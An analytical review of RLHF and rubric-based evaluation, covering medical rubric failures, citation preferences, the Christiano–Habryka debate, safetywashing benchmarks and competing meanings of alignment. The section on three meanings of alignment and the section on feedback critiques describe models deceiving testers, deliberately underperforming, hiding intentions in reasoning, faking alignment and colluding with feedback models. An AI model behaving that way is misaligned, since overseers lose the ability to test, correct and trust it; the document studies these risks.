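In the Oxford study *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took answers from an OpenAI model and had another model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. They changed as little else as possible, then graded both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

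On HealthBench and two similar tests, ties were the most common result. The researchers averaged the results, counting a win for the original answer as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0. An average of 0.5 would mean that the rubric scores did not distinguish the two versions. HealthBench's average was 0.599, about what the original would score by winning 40 of 100 pairs, tying 40 and losing 20. The average was close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional, a newer test with about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's 11.

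The rubrics were better at catching mistakes that a physician would expect, such as telling a patient with urgent symptoms to wait. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. A physician can foresee that a model might play down chest pain but cannot list every number it might get wrong.

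Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones that the grader had not learned about. Checking each claim against a web search found about 78% of the errors in a set of tied pairs. It flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody established how many of those flags were real mistakes.

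The inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own, so the study does not show how many dangerous answers get high scores in practice. But the weakness matters more in training than in testing, because training does not teach a model to avoid errors that do not lower its score. Farrow and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Mahmoud and others, which found that training on rubric rewards made answers more complete but less factual.

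### Experts without criteria

Because rubrics miss so much, a developer might prefer to ask experts which answer is better. Such projects tend to leave the criteria unspecified, on the theory that experts know what matters and that a reward model will learn their standards from their choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what experts reward, based on two datasets in which researchers compared AI answers to scientific questions.

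The first collection, SciArena, has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers. The second, ResearchQA, has only 169, by 31 annotators with or studying for doctorates. Hou and colleagues estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer on some feature grew by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
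|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (could be chance) | +21.4 |

Both groups preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. The researchers warn that even experts can make "lazy or heuristic assessments" of citations, and recommend giving them explicit criteria or tools that show the relevant passage of each source. Length influenced the ResearchQA annotators most, which looks like the shortcut that less expert annotators had taken with summaries.

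These figures are correlations, and some of the preferences are sensible. A citation missing from the reference list is a fault, and too many citations make a paragraph tiresome to read. Longer answers may also have covered more. But counting citations does not reveal whether the sources support the claims, and a reward model trained on these choices could learn to produce a varied, tidy list of references without learning to cite accurately.

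Replacing the experts with language models would not solve this. Three of the four model judges in the study favoured longer answers in both collections, and none showed the experts' strong dislike of mismatched citations. The judges could not open the sources. When the researchers put false publication dates in one answer's reference list or scrambled the titles, the judges became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose it. Swapping the web addresses so that each title led to the wrong paper made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it.

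## The dispute over safety and capability

Several people who developed training on human feedback say they did it to make future AI safer. Critics reply that it mainly helped companies build and sell powerful AI sooner. Both sides are describing the same experiments, but they disagree about what would have happened without the work and about what "safety" means.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF and co-wrote its two summarisation papers. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the work as a first step towards harder methods. In his view, the simplest plausible way to make an AI system safe is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people may be unable to judge the consequences, and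 a system might behave well only until it could do serious damage.

Christiano was more interested in possible remedies, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. But these also require a model to learn from human judgments, which are expensive. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong later. In 2017, a project on games and simulated robots showed that it could work, with feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano argues that researchers learn more from building a basic version and studying its failures than from predicting them, and that the same skills and software are useful for more ambitious methods.

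As for the downsides, Christiano thought RLHF had added little to companies' profits by early 2023, because training on sample answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became profitable. Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF might have led people to underestimate their models, with progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Christiano's "wild" guess was that their own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

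### Days, weeks or months

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after ChatGPT, and many readers found its argument hard to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that published it, argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka estimated that its effect on AI was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, was trained for conversation and had a much better underlying model, and because the public had not noticed how good such models had become.

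The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money seemed more likely than most AI investment to go towards general AI. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean RLHF accounted for at least four to eight of those weeks. These estimates combine several guesses, and they don't include the number of new companies joining the race, which worried Habryka just as much.

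The main remaining dispute was whether ChatGPT could have done as well without RLHF. People compared two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which had learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and a commenter noted that they might also have had different training data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which an outside observer guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than older models without RLHF did.

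The comparison of the two OpenAI models tests reinforcement learning more than human feedback, because both models depended on people's ratings. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) also kept the reward model but replaced the usual reinforcement learning with a simpler loop, in which a language model wrote a batch of answers, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. The resulting model scored higher than ordinary RLHF on the reward model, and about as well when GPT-4 judged the answers. A model that only imitated the preferred answers in existing comparison data did worse on many tests, partly because many of those answers were poor. Reinforcement learning may therefore have been replaceable, as Christiano said, but the human comparisons much less so. OpenAI's summarization results are also evidence against the claim that imitation works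 nearly as well, since a model trained on comparisons easily beat an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

### Work that would have happened anyway

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF without any concern for safety, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

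The reply answers the dilemma as stated, but its reasoning also limits the defence. If the early work brought RLHF forward by a year, it gave companies an extra year to sell better chatbots and safety researchers an extra year to study how the method fails. If the commercial harm was small because others were about to do the work, the head start for safety was short for the same reason. The defence depends on safety researchers having made better use of the time than companies did, and neither side of the dispute tried to measure whether they did.

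Companies now have a clear commercial incentive to use RLHF. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, and that companies want both regardless of any concern about catastrophe. Critics see this as a reason for safety researchers to work on something else. Dung and Mai count it as an advantage, because a company may decide not to use a safety method that worsens performance or costs money. However, RLHF's profitability in 2025 does not show that companies were about to develop it in 2017, when most researchers doubted that it was practical.

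### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurement. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. If $z_{ij}$ is how far model $i$ is above or below the average on test $j$, in standard deviations, its score is a weighted sum:

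$$C_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i12}$$

The weights spread the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The resulting single score, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models with no ties, the correlation is:

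$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For five models, the correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. If only two neighbouring models swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and reported correlations as percentages.

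| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
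| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two tests of how well models match human preferences, were therefore about as closely related to capability as ordinary capability tests are. This weakens the case for using such preferences as evidence of good values. Ren and colleagues list several arguments they regard as unreliable without data, including the complaint that "alignment" has come to mean *business alignment*, or satisfying people's preferences about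 code, summaries and copy-editing. Their figures for the two preference tests fit that complaint.

Results on the ethics tests were more mixed. More capable models were better at identifying what is moral, but they behaved worse in the adventure games and were more sycophantic. A model that answers a moral question correctly can evidently still fail to act on that answer, though the researchers warn against assuming that every test of behaviour will show the same pattern.

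### What a correlation can show

These results come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which are far behind today's, and later models have not always followed the same trends. In OpenAI's own tests, its 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o but validated users less, after OpenAI worked to reduce sycophancy. These single comparisons don't establish new correlations, but they suggest that the figures in the table partly reflect how developers were training their models in 2024.

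A benchmark can be useful for safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Richer countries have lower infant mortality, but infant mortality is still worth measuring, and a poor country can reduce it without first becoming rich. Similarly, TruthfulQA scores rise with capability across many models, but InstructGPT scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA while doing slightly worse on reading tests, so the benchmark could detect an improvement that had another cause.

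Ren and colleagues themselves give an example of this, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It is useful for comparing two ways of adjusting the same model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, because more accurate models get better Brier scores even if they judge their own confidence no better. A measure that removes the effect of accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. The researchers prefer benchmarks that separate the two by design, since they doubt that developers will follow a rule to compare only similar models.

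The size of a correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. The capability scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test will separate models that far apart. Among models of similar ability, the same benchmark might mostly measure something other than capability. Even a correlation of 80% leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), and that third may include the differences a safety researcher cares about.

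Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, because a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Their strongest conclusion is that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on one that persists or gets worse. This advice is sensible if the trend continues, but it offers little help to people using a model that still has the first problem.

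### Three meanings of alignment

Some of the dispute comes from the word itself. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three aims that researchers call alignment:

| Aim | What has to be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The model's measurable behaviour | What its developers intend |
| Social judiciousness | The system as people actually use it | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
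| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very powerful future systems | Outcomes in which AI does not seize control |

Jha and colleagues classify InstructGPT, whose paper discusses users' intentions, under task reliability. Task reliability is close to capability improvement, and social judiciousness is close to value alignment. Takeover avoidance, the aim behind Christiano's work, fits neither category well. Christiano could therefore describe the summarisation project as safety research, while a critic could point out that its annotators judged only the quality of summaries, and neither would be wrong about the facts.

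One change to a model can help with one aim and hinder another. For example, training an assistant to invent fewer facts gives a doctor who asks about a drug a more reliable answer and reduces the misinformation that reaches the public. But someone worried about an AI takeover fears a competent system with the wrong goals. If the training also gives the model a more accurate picture of its own situation, a model with hidden goals could work out when people are testing it, deceive them more convincingly, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. From that point of view, reducing invented facts may be undesirable unless developers also add specific safeguards.

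This argument describes a possible effect, and Jha and colleagues list its size as an open question. The effect could also be the opposite, since people might use a more truthful model to check a less trustworthy one. In their other example, training penalises bad-looking reasoning in the text that some models write out before answering, and the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered the model's reasoning as well as its answers, so this concern applies to a method already in use.

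One objection is that the three aims conflict only occasionally. Jha and colleagues agree that some measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, serve more than one aim. But they reply that anyone who thinks the aims broadly fit together needs to argue for it, and that even a shared measure can go wrong. For example, a regulator worried about models copying themselves might order an "alignment audit" and get a test for demographic bias. This example supports their advice to say which aim is meant, but it does not show that conflicts are common. They also go too far in concluding that no single ideal could cover all three aims. People can have an overall idea of a good car even though low price and safety sometimes conflict.

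### Can feedback deliver ethics?

A different group of critics thinks feedback training cannot achieve even the second aim. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) called it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI, and called value alignment an impossible task from a purely technical point of view. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), softened "woefully" to "deeply" and added that the method may be counterproductive if developers treat it as a complete solution. The critics accept that feedback has improved models' performance.

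Critics object to each of the three goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that choosing the less harmful of two replies tolerates harm, because both may be harmful. Annotators also judge text in isolation, whereas many harms depend on who uses a system and where. Honesty requires a model to report how sure it is, but the critics say that language models cannot examine their own workings, so "I'm not sure" is just a likely piece of text. Training for helpfulness also makes a model sound more like a person, with phrases such as "I'm sorry", which may mislead users about what they are talking to.

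The argument about context is the strongest of these, because annotators can't know how a reply will be used, however well they choose between replies. The argument about comparisons is weaker in principle, since repeatedly favouring the less harmful reply can still change a model a great deal. In practice it has some force, given that nearly half of the "harmless" replies Chehbouni and colleagues checked in Anthropic's data were harmful. The argument about honesty supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. If a model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, its users can rely on that figure whether or not the model has any insight into itself.

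Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace the deeper problem to what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". A general-purpose assistant has no clear limits on its use, so nobody can write a full list of requirements for it, whereas an engineer can list what a railway signal must never do. In the 2024 version of their paper, they recommended smaller models with limited purposes. In both versions, they want institutions and the people affected to help decide what counts as safe.

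The best reply is that feedback doesn't have to be sufficient on its own. In most fields where accidents can be catastrophic, engineers use several layers of protection and expect each to fail sometimes. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

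Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven safety methods. They tentatively judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven general problems they considered, including models that only pretend to be aligned and tasks that people cannot judge well. In their assessment, training on AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI, has the same five weaknesses, and the model giving feedback could also collude with the model being trained. Adding it to RLHF may therefore provide much less protection than adding a method with different weaknesses.

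The reply is a good defence of using RLHF, but not of claims that it *ensures* good values, which Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mainly attack. It also leaves room for their own proposals, because a law, or a public body with the power to stop a product, would have weaknesses too, but probably different ones from a reward model's. Christiano, for one, never thought that simple human feedback would be enough.

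### Three tests of motive

Researchers' own statements are the most direct evidence of why they collected feedback, but such statements are easy to make. Ren and colleagues note that companies have reason to describe their work as safety research when regulators are watching, as do academics applying for safety grants. Statements are stronger evidence if researchers made them before there was much to gain. Christiano's defence dates from after ChatGPT's success, but Christiano had first written about the approach in 2015, and OpenAI had already given safety as a reason in its 2019 paper.

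Another test is what the researchers measured, which is harder to fake and a better guide to what the trained model will do. By this test, the summarisation projects were about capability. But researchers can only measure what exists, and in 2019 no system was capable enough for anyone to test whether feedback would prevent an AI takeover. The test therefore tends to misclassify early work on distant problems.

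The third test is whether a company would have paid for the work out of self-interest. A funder deciding where extra money would make a difference needs to know this. The test is a poor guide to motive, because people can sincerely want to do something that is also profitable. It doesn't separate values from capability either, since a company may train its chatbot not to insult customers for purely commercial reasons. The answer can also change over time, as it did for RLHF between 2017 and 2023.

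The three tests can give different answers for the same project. Mukobi and colleagues said they wanted to make alignment safer and more accessible, and they reported better results on safety with no significant change in general capability. When a questionnaire about catastrophic risk asked how their work might make matters worse, they answered that an easier method could make chatbots more usable, increase hype and attract more investment. The project looks like safety research by its stated aims and, for the most part, by its measured results, but a company that wanted a simpler way to train a chatbot could have had good reason to fund the same experiments.
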